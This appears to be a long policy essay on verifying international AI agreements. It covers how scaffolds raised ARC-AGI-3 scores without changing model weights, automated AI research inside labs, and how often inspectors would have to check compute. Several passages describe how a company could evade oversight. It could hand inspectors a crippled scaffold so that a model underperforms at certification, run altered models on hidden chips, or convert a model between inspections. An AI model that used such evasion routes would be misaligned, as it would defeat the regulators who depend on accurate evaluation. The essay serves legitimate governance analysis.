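The third result for Sol comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write the rules of a game as a computer program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan moves. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, they ran that game again at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score. Part of the gain therefore came from second attempts, which were selected using the benchmark's own scores. Even so, the weights were the same in all three rows, and the whole improvement came within about a month of the model's release.

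The model still matters, although the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, might suggest otherwise. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on games where Sol had scored 7.8 per cent two months earlier. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score only to 38.3 per cent, though that was on the public games. A stronger model seems to make better use of the same kind of help.

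The scaffold can also change which model scores higher. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent with the standard scaffold, well above GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the scaffold behind each score, Astra leads by 100 to 97.72. An inspector using these games to decide which model needs closer supervision might choose differently depending on the set-up.

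OpenAI's view of its July result is roughly that the adapter adds no ability and the standard scaffold was hiding what the model could already do. Its reason is that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold as a fair way to compare companies' models, and expects a future general AI to cope with it. A verifier doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view a low score in the file could belong to a model that does far better in use.

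It is less clear how far these gains extend beyond games. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Schema exploits this, since a program can reproduce the rules of such a game, but nobody can write an equally exact program for a market or a biology experiment. Keeping track of earlier reasoning should help with almost any long task, but a jump from 13 to 95 per cent on AI research is unlikely.

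### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Many rules for AI use training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that such rules would stop working if developers came to rely on inference for further gains. A model below the threshold could then match one above it by using more computation on each task.

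The hypothetical model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train, just below the European threshold. Its owner could use a hundred times as much inference computation on every task without adding to the training total.

Ord distinguishes this from using inference within a training programme, where he finds the effects harder to predict. A developer might let a model think for a long time, train a successor to give equally good answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the successor. Ord considers this a possible form of recursive self-improvement. It would also turn an expensive, temporary gain into a permanent one, but the new weights would not match the certificate.

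He also saw some reassurance in inference scaling. The owner pays for training once but pays for inference every time it uses the model. If the first systems to match human experts need enormous amounts of inference, their owners will be able to run fewer of them, and the effect on the world will be smaller at first.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already offered a partial answer in 2024. They defended training thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and would use other evidence to decide what to do about those models. This seems right but incomplete. The ARC-AGI-3 results give it some support, since better models gained more from their scaffolds. But a filter applied only once, before the scaffold improves, could miss a model that would later deserve a closer look.

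Counting inference computation as well would help with brute-force methods, such as making fifty attempts at everything, but it would have missed the gains from the provider adapter, which made GPT-6 Astra both better and cheaper to run. At the "high" effort setting, the score rose from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent while the cost at retail prices fell from $40,705 to $18,817. ARC Prize found that the adapter used about half as many tokens on games that the model solved with both scaffolds. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch, so the exact saving is somewhat uncertain.

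With the standard scaffold, the score rose from 17.5 per cent at "low" reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at "max". With the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", when the adapter presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, it raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Better handling of the conversation may account for much of that gain. A meter on the company's chips would have recorded less computation as the system improved.

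### What a test at certification covers

A certificate saying that a particular commercial training run produced particular weights remains true whatever the owner later builds around them. The benchmark scores in the same file apply only to those weights used with a particular scaffold, reasoning effort, set of tools and number of attempts. Inspectors would need to record all of these for a score to be of much use later. They would also need to repeat some tests, because ARC Prize's published scores each come from a single test run, and small differences between single runs may be chance.

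Inspectors could try to test a model with the best scaffold available, but the best one known when Sol was released was out of date within weeks. The people who knew most about which settings worked best for Sol also worked for its developer, OpenAI. OpenAI looked for better settings because Sol's low score puzzled it, and it had every reason to publish what it found. A company that wants its model certified as harmless has the opposite incentive. It could give the inspectors a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning after every step, and they would need considerable expertise of their own to notice that the model was underperforming.

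Requiring the company to supply the scaffold it uses in its products would make this harder, though its staff might use a better one. The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed would also help. But a buffer wide enough to allow for a rise like Sol's would rule out many models that companies want to sell.

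## When does internal use turn a commercial model into an automated AI researcher?

A company can put a certified model to a new purpose by giving it different work, without changing its weights or scaffold. A customer might ask a coding assistant why a payments program runs slowly. An engineer at the company that built the assistant might ask it the same question about a training program, and the answer could help the company finish its next model sooner. That engineer is still in charge of the research, but an automated AI researcher would need little human help. By late 2026, the leading companies had gone part of the way towards building one.

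### The research loop

Suppose a researcher at the imagined company suspects that the filter for its training data throws away useful web pages. Somebody has to decide whether to use any chips to test the idea, write a new filter, train one small model on data from the old filter and another on data from the new one, and fix any crashes. Then somebody has to judge whether the second model is better or the difference is due to chance. The answer usually suggests another idea, and the process repeats.

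OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how much of this loop the company's agents now do. OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 its researchers mostly used agents to write code. By August they used agents more for every type of work, with a notable rise in technical help and monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

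Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at retail prices. But people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

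OpenAI concludes that it has built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based this conclusion on its own measurements and used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, had already said in July that he would pick GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*. GPT-5.6 was a publicly announced model, not a special one for research.

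### Same weights, different access

The two engineers with slow programs could be using identical weights. Their situations differ mainly in what the model can access. At the developer, an agent may be able to start experiments on a large cluster, edit the training code, read records of earlier experiments, including unpublished failures, and work with the weights of unreleased models. It may also run with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

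OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding product, to monitor and debug the training run for new releases of Codex. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite this in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* as an example of what developers already make public. An inspector who compared the weights of the research team's copy with those on the customer servers might have found no difference. A list of what each copy had permission to do would have been more informative.

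### Two definitions of internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues instead define it by the work the model does, whether or not the public can also buy the model. A model counts if its developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or infrastructure. These include AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and keeping the core systems running.

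For a certified commercial model, the definitions tend to give opposite answers. The model no longer meets the older definition's requirement of exclusive use once the company starts selling it, even if thousands of copies are working on its successor. Charnock and colleagues worded their definition to avoid this. The older definition could still apply, because Stix and colleagues count prompts and connected databases as part of an AI system, along with the weights. A private research scaffold around a public model might then be a separate system that only the developer uses. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to suggest that reading.

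The definition based on tasks suits a verifier better, though it is harder to apply. An inspector can check from outside whether a model is on sale, but has to see inside the company to learn what its staff use the model for (a later section discusses how). The list of tasks is also very broad. Every leading developer uses its models to write code and test other models, so nearly all these developers would meet the definition all the time, and so would a company doing only safety research. Neither definition clearly covers a model that one AI company sells to another, which uses it to speed up its own research.

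### How many researchers could one cluster run?

Suppose the imagined company pre-trained its model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. It would need about 2,600 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. Generating a token takes a third of the arithmetic of training on one. If the chips were as efficient at generating text as at training, the same cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or 450 billion a day.

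If each agent uses 10 million tokens a day, or about 116 a second, the cluster could run 45,000 agents. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the company serves no customers from these chips and leaves out the extra arithmetic for long texts. Reading new text takes as much arithmetic as generating it, so the 10 million tokens include everything the agent reads or writes, except text the scaffold has already processed and stored. If the chips averaged only 10 per cent of their peak speed, as they might when generating text, the number of agents would fall to about 11,000.

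A more serious problem is that 45,000 agents would have no chips left for experiments. Suppose each agent keeps one H100 busy with experiments, which is modest by the standards of AI research. The cluster then supports far fewer agents, and how efficiently it generates text hardly matters:

| Use of the 2,600 chips | Generating at 40% of peak | Generating at 10% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Only running agents | 45,000 agents | 11,000 agents |
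| Running agents, with one chip each for experiments | 2,500 agents | 2,100 agents |

So the company could run a couple of thousand automated researchers, but each could do only a few experiments. The cluster could hold the fleet of thousands that Hendrycks gave as an example of a red line, and it is about a quarter of the size that satellites reliably detect. Whether the fleet would achieve much depends on how well the agents choose their experiments.

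### How well models choose experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability separately from programming. They wrote eight research problems on subjects such as choosing pre-training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the code in every run. Each run could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

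They recruited 24 people with research experience, some of it at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. They scored each model by how much chip time it saved. If the best human attempt took 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 a run, against $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Developers had released all of the models tested. In a separate trial, Opus 4.8 did both the programming and the choosing, and performed about as well as it had when the work was divided, so a single commercial model can already carry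 out the whole research cycle on a small problem.

The quality of models' final results improved much more slowly than their speed at reaching a good answer. Measured by how far a model got with its full 40 hours, progress doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of recent acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions to look for new ideas. None contained a component that was new to the published literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72 per cent of their submissions combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a standard recipe and 8 per cent modified an existing component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

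The other weaknesses are probably more important. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The test also gave models a fast and accurate score to aim for, which is rare in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of another Claude model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems, and it exaggerates the model's disadvantage because the experts had been able to use the score.

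TasteVal also gave every participant a problem to solve, so it didn't test how well they could decide which problems are worth solving. Two other tests suggest that models are worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time, while Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time and chance would give 50. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models propose research using only papers available up to 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions about as well as people did, but did much worse than people on concrete approaches. This test is slightly unfair, since a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count as a miss.

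### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Anthropic has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive when using Mythos Preview, a model it developed in early 2026. This is the company's own figure for its own product, and it measures individual people's work. A researcher who finishes the code in a quarter of the time may still have to wait just as long for the experiment. The volume of code can also overstate the gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took this to imply a gain of somewhat more than twofold for each researcher. His argument, in METR's *Notes*, relies on standard economic assumptions rather than on timing people at work.

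METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI has sped up the work of a whole laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

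METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Another explanation doesn't require AI to have done much of the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar speedup in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. METR itself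 thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has sustained the pace since.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the pre-training losses that Pachocki published in November, which cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A break like this is roughly what one would expect if AI had begun to do much of OpenAI's research, so the losses seem at first to offer independent support.

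But the timing also fits a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its old problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and then used computing power that it hadn't been able to put into pre-training before. The record of losses can't settle which explanation is right, because it shows how good the models were and not who did the work. It may also exaggerate the change in what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how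 well they use additional output tokens.

Forecasters have nevertheless brought their dates forward considerably. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. Their main reason was METR's estimate, which they convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. The update therefore follows from METR's finding and shouldn't count as separate evidence. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, much of the case for the new dates fails as well.

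Anthropic has its own threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. This kind of threshold measures what people worry about, but it takes months of results to tell whether a company has crossed it, and people will then disagree about the cause.

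### What could hold the research back

The main counterargument is that more productive staff don't shorten every part of research, such as waiting for experiments. If staff work takes up 55 per cent of the time needed to improve a model and waiting for experiments takes the other 45, making the staff four times as productive cuts the 55 to about 14. The whole job then takes 59 per cent as long, so progress is 1.7 times as fast. Even infinitely productive staff would only raise that to 2.2. The 55 per cent is the share that would reconcile Anthropic's fourfold gain with a 1.7-fold speed-up, not a measurement, but it shows how a large gain in each person's productivity can lead to a moderate gain for the company.

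OpenAI gives some evidence that chips are scarce in this sense. On 7 August 2026 it found signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly put chips to work on other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. People with spare chips would have had no reason to be so quick. (It also suggests that restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole.)

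OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and says that computing power may matter more as other limits ease. The results on judgement fit this expectation, since high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and models did poorly at telling good proposals from bad ones. If agents can't tell which of their ideas are promising, running a thousand of them will mostly use up computing power.

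The best reply is that better judgement reduces the need for experiments. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 applied to the imagined company's real research, the 45 per cent spent on experiments would shrink to about 20, and the overall speed-up would rise from 1.7 to 3. If the multiplier halved, as it roughly did for Opus 5.0 when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the overall speed-up would be only 1.9. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how far success on tidy problems with one chip carries over to messy problems with thousands, which nobody has publicly tested.

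There is also some doubt about which kind of research matters most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Large numbers of agents may be better suited to selecting and writing data than to inventing new designs, because much of the data work consists of small, separate judgements. But the largest training runs in the study used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of the number used to train the imagined model, and the balance could be different at full scale.

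METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives this finding a lot of weight. It counts against the idea that the speed-up is already over, but it is weaker as a forecast because a bottleneck often becomes visible only once everything else has sped up. The evidence seems to support a real but moderate acceleration at one company, where people still choose the direction of research. It doesn't rule out a much larger acceleration within a year or two, and an inspection regime would have to last longer than that.

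### How long before release?

Developers have rarely published the date when their own staff started using a new model. Anthropic said only that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", as Charnock and colleagues note. OpenAI was running reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July 2026, but its account doesn't give the date staff first used Astra for other research. In November, OpenAI's record of pre-training losses included a model that METR describes only as internal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after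 that date.

The interval could also grow. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may hold back their best systems to keep an advantage over competitors, and may only ever use some of them internally. A certified model that never went on sale would look suspicious, but a month's delay would not. In those four weeks, the imagined company's 2,100 to 2,500 agents, with one experimental chip each, could do 59,000 to 70,000 days of research.

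## Must verification continue after training, and how soon would a change have to be noticed?

A company could do those four weeks of research without training a new model or changing the one inspectors have on file. So whether inspectors can stop after certifying a training run depends on what they want to rule out.

### Three different claims

A developer might want a verifier to accept any of three claims about its chips: that nobody has used them for forbidden training (the training claim), that they run only approved models (the model claim), and that those models do only approved work (the use claim). *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system with much the same goals. It would distinguish inference from training, and check that a data centre runs only approved models and scaffolds and does not use them for blacklisted purposes.

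One claim can be true while another is false. For example, a company might break a ban on further training but use the altered model only for customer service. For each claim, the table shows which of the changes described above a working check would catch.

| Change after certification | Training claim | Model claim | Use claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | Only if the rule covers very small runs | Yes, once the altered model runs | Only if its work changes |
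| Adding an adapter | Only if the rule covers very small runs | Only if the check covers adapter files | Only if its work changes |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | Yes, if the rule covers post-training | Yes, once the altered model runs | Only if its work changes |
| Teaching an undeclared model | Only if inspectors can see the chips that train the student | Only if the student runs on monitored chips | Yes, if the rule forbids making training data |
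| Better scaffold or more inference | No | Only if approval covers the scaffold and settings | Only if its work changes |
| Moving copies to in-house AI research | No | No | Yes |

Inspectors who can check the model claim, by confirming which model a chip is running, will catch an altered model even if the company trained it somewhere they have never seen, because it no longer matches the approved fingerprint. They will miss it if the company runs it on hidden chips. Checks of training and of model identity both miss the last change in the table, which is the one MAIM is most meant to deter.

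### Checking only the large training runs

Shavit's scheme covers only large training runs, and there are good reasons for that limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that computing power suits verification because inspectors can measure it, for example by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. Only a few companies have enough of it to matter. Inspecting a training run also reveals nothing about customers' conversations, whereas monitoring how people use a model could reveal a lot (a later section discusses these privacy risks).

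A limit on large training runs would also somewhat restrain later changes. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scaffolds all build on a base model, and in the ARC-AGI-3 games the stronger model gained more from the same kind of help. If nobody could pre-train a better base model, further gains would probably become harder and harder to get.

But they could improve a lot first, as OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 showed. A rule aimed at large training runs would also miss the imagined company's reinforcement learning, which used only 1.4 per cent as much computation as its pre-training.

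Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also concentrate on large training runs, but they don't claim that verifying these is enough. They chose a limit on pre-training as a proxy because it makes the possible methods easy to lay out, and they expect that countries may later have to focus on inference or post-training. They wrote this in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

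Monitoring inference has been called "critical to many policy goals". One such goal is to make sure that a developer uses a model only as its safety case allows. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular use is safe. Monitoring has also been called difficult, because the verifier has to know about all the inference and monitor all of it. After a single training run, the owner can copy the finished model to any suitable chips and run it for years.

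The paper's most promising answer is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and then watch that data centre closely. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper says this might work if only a few data centres hold the weights. The security would have to be very good, because a model like the imagined company's would fit on a portable drive.

### Covering deployment as well

Other proposals set rules for both development and deployment from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the checks on declared uses from those on undeclared uses. For declared uses, the verifier confirms that the models and their outputs were produced as the prover says, then tests whether the models, data and code meet the rules. For undeclared uses, the verifier accounts for all the computing at known data centres and looks for hidden ones.

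The search for undeclared uses matters a great deal for internal deployment, because checks built for the public can miss it even when they work perfectly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), for example, describes a cryptographic method by which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. A customer could use such a proof to make sure that nobody had substituted a cheaper model. But no customer would ask for proofs about an internal research agent whose answers never leave the company. Anthropic suggests that the method could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. For that, a verifier would need proofs that covered the company's internal inference as well as the inference it sells.

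Baker and colleagues' plan deliberately excludes small-scale activity. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which would include the imagined company's cluster of 2,600 chips if it spent a few months on automated research. The plan would not directly cover the reinforcement learning that prepared the model for that work, because that training takes about 3,700 chip-days, while even 2,000 chips running for two months amount to 120,000. The verifier would have to detect the altered model later, when the company ran it on a large scale.

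They also warn that a state can verify compliance with a technical rule perfectly and still have chosen the wrong rule. For example, reliable proof that training took fewer than some number of operations doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends an agreement called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They declare their chips and pause all new training, while data centres continue to run approved models. Training resumes later under rules that open AI research to inspection and gradually raise the permitted level of ability. The agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. The group does not expect governments to follow the plan.

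The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives some of its estimates in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

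During the pause, inspectors would check the training claim and the model claim together. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) uses "inference-only verification" for methods meant to show that monitored chips only run permitted models. The alternative is training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui thinks training verification is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

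If inspectors check that chips are running only inference, they don't have to separate permitted training from forbidden training. This could also make a pause cheaper. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that the tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them reopen. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* agrees that with proofs of inference-only use, a pause might require less political will, but it suggests a much simpler method, in which governments put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together.

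A complete pause on training would also restrict research more than the table suggests, because most AI experiments, like the earlier test of a data filter, involve training a model. Thousands of agents could still read papers, write code and propose algorithms, but they couldn't test most of their ideas.

Some useful work could continue without training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, notes that companies might generate data during a pause and save it for later training, and that people would keep making inference more efficient. Agents could also improve their own scaffolds, which requires no training.

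### Why inference checks may not be enough

Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she doesn't call it useless or argue for rushing into training verification. Her warning seems right to me for planning, because a pause will eventually end and someone will then have to inspect training.

Unused software improvements would also pile up while training runs waited for approval. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a software overhang. Companies could apply the improvements all at once when inspectors approved a run, and other countries could steal them in the meantime. Banning all training would slow this buildup by blocking most experiments, but delaying only large runs would slow it much less, since researchers could keep testing ideas on small models.

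The technical barriers may not last either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes several restrictions on data centres and guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that get round them, unless AI greatly sped up the research. That year could be enough if governments used it to build better verification. The argument therefore supports starting with inference, but only if others work on training verification at the same time.

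Hidden chips are a further weakness, because inspectors could find every declared data centre in order and still not know about a project running elsewhere. By Epoch AI's count, 1.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips is about 300,000, more than a hundred times the number in the imagined company's cluster. A hidden project might well need a decade if it had to develop its own models, but if it stole the weights of a strong approved model, it could start fine-tuning that model and running thousands of copies immediately.

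### Limiting research instead of watching it

Governments could limit the computing power available for research so that they would not have to judge what each copy of a model is doing. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their computation on inference for outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research. They would have to publish the safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that used this research to improve its models would share the improvement with its competitors.

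This would leave 130 of the imagined company's 2,600 chips for capabilities research. If each agent had one chip for experiments, the company could run 105 to 125 automated researchers, compared with 2,100 to 2,500 on the whole cluster. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of the computation, which would double the effective computation for capabilities research.

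An inspector would then mostly need to know whether a chip was serving an outside customer. Companies could still cheat, for instance by listing a friendly firm as a customer while it used the chips to generate training data for them. The proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Small errors would also matter. If the company secretly moved 2 per cent of its customer-serving chips (36 chips) to research, its research computation would increase by 28 per cent.

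Another of the group's options is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. If efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, as in TasteVal, the models allowed for research would be about an eighth as efficient at this as the newest ones. Real research may not follow that trend.

A delay of this kind again requires monitoring how models are used. Lifland explains that auditors would have to separate internal from external work and confirm that no internal job ran a restricted model. They would also have to check that the company wasn't getting research from publicly available models, including other companies' models. And they would have to account for all the chips, because a company can defeat almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

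A cap on research computation seems the more practical of the two, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can interpret conversations. It would slow automated research without stopping it, and better judgement about experiments would make up for some of the lost time. People disagree about whether slowing is enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

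### How quickly inspectors would have to act

Suppose a company begins converting its certified model just after inspectors leave. They can't discover the change until their next check. They then need time to work out what they have found, and governments need time to respond. In the worst case, the verifier is in time only if

checking interval + analysis + response < conversion time

If a conversion lasted two weeks, the imagined company could do its 3,700 chip-days of reinforcement learning with about 265 chips, or 465 if the chips generated text more slowly.

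| Time between checks | Analysis | Response | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days | 7 days | 42 days | 28 days late |
| 7 days | 5 days | 7 days | 19 days | 5 days late |
| 1 day | 5 days | 7 days | 13 days | 1 day to spare |
| 1 day | 5 days | 14 days | 20 days | 6 days late |

If analysis and response together take more than two weeks, even continuous monitoring will be too late. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, even though the company cooperated.

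The calculation also assumes that a check never misses anything. Suppose instead that each check has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the conversion, and that analysis and response take three days each. The inspectors then have to detect it before the eighth day. Weekly checks give them one chance and daily checks give them seven, which raises the probability of detecting it in time from 50 to 99 per cent if the checks are independent. They may not be, because a company that has found a blind spot in the monitoring will probably get past all seven.

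Another weakness of regular inspections is that the company knows when to hide things. Inspectors could arrive at random, once a week on average, but then there would be a 32 per cent chance that nobody came in the first eight days. Automatic monitoring between visits would help with both problems.

The response to a detected change is the least developed part of most plans. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to make computation visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, because one party could otherwise abuse its power to shut down another's chips. The safeguard is sensible, but each extra approval would delay the response.

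Companies could agree to suspend an altered model while inspectors investigate. With daily checks and a suspension within a day, the verifier would stop the work within two days of its start, and the analysis could then take as long as necessary. False alarms would disrupt the company's business, so it would want a high standard of evidence before anyone suspended a model that customers depended on. Refusing to cooperate could itself count as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, so they don't have to prove what the state is hiding.

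### When conversion takes minutes

Many of the changes in the table can be made in much less than two weeks. The imagined company could finish the same reinforcement learning in one and a half to two and a half days if it used all 2,600 chips. Fine-tuning can take minutes, and moving a model from customer service to research may require only a change of permissions. A company can also collect training tasks and build a research scaffold beforehand without breaking any rule, and leave the forbidden step until last.

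If a change takes only minutes, no schedule of inspections can catch it before it is complete. The verifier can require approval before the change, or can aim to act before the converted model has done something that is hard to reverse. Hendrycks expected fully automated research to take months to reach a dangerous result. In an example the AI Futures Project calls highly uncertain, progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task takes a year and a half at full speed. On either estimate, monthly checks might be frequent enough to stop the research before it gets that far.

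But even if inspectors made the company delete the weights, its researchers would still know what they had learned, such as a better training method. The time remaining is also hard to estimate. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting until models are nearly dangerous to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. This is a reason for verifiers to leave a wide margin between the planned response and the estimated deadline.

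### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

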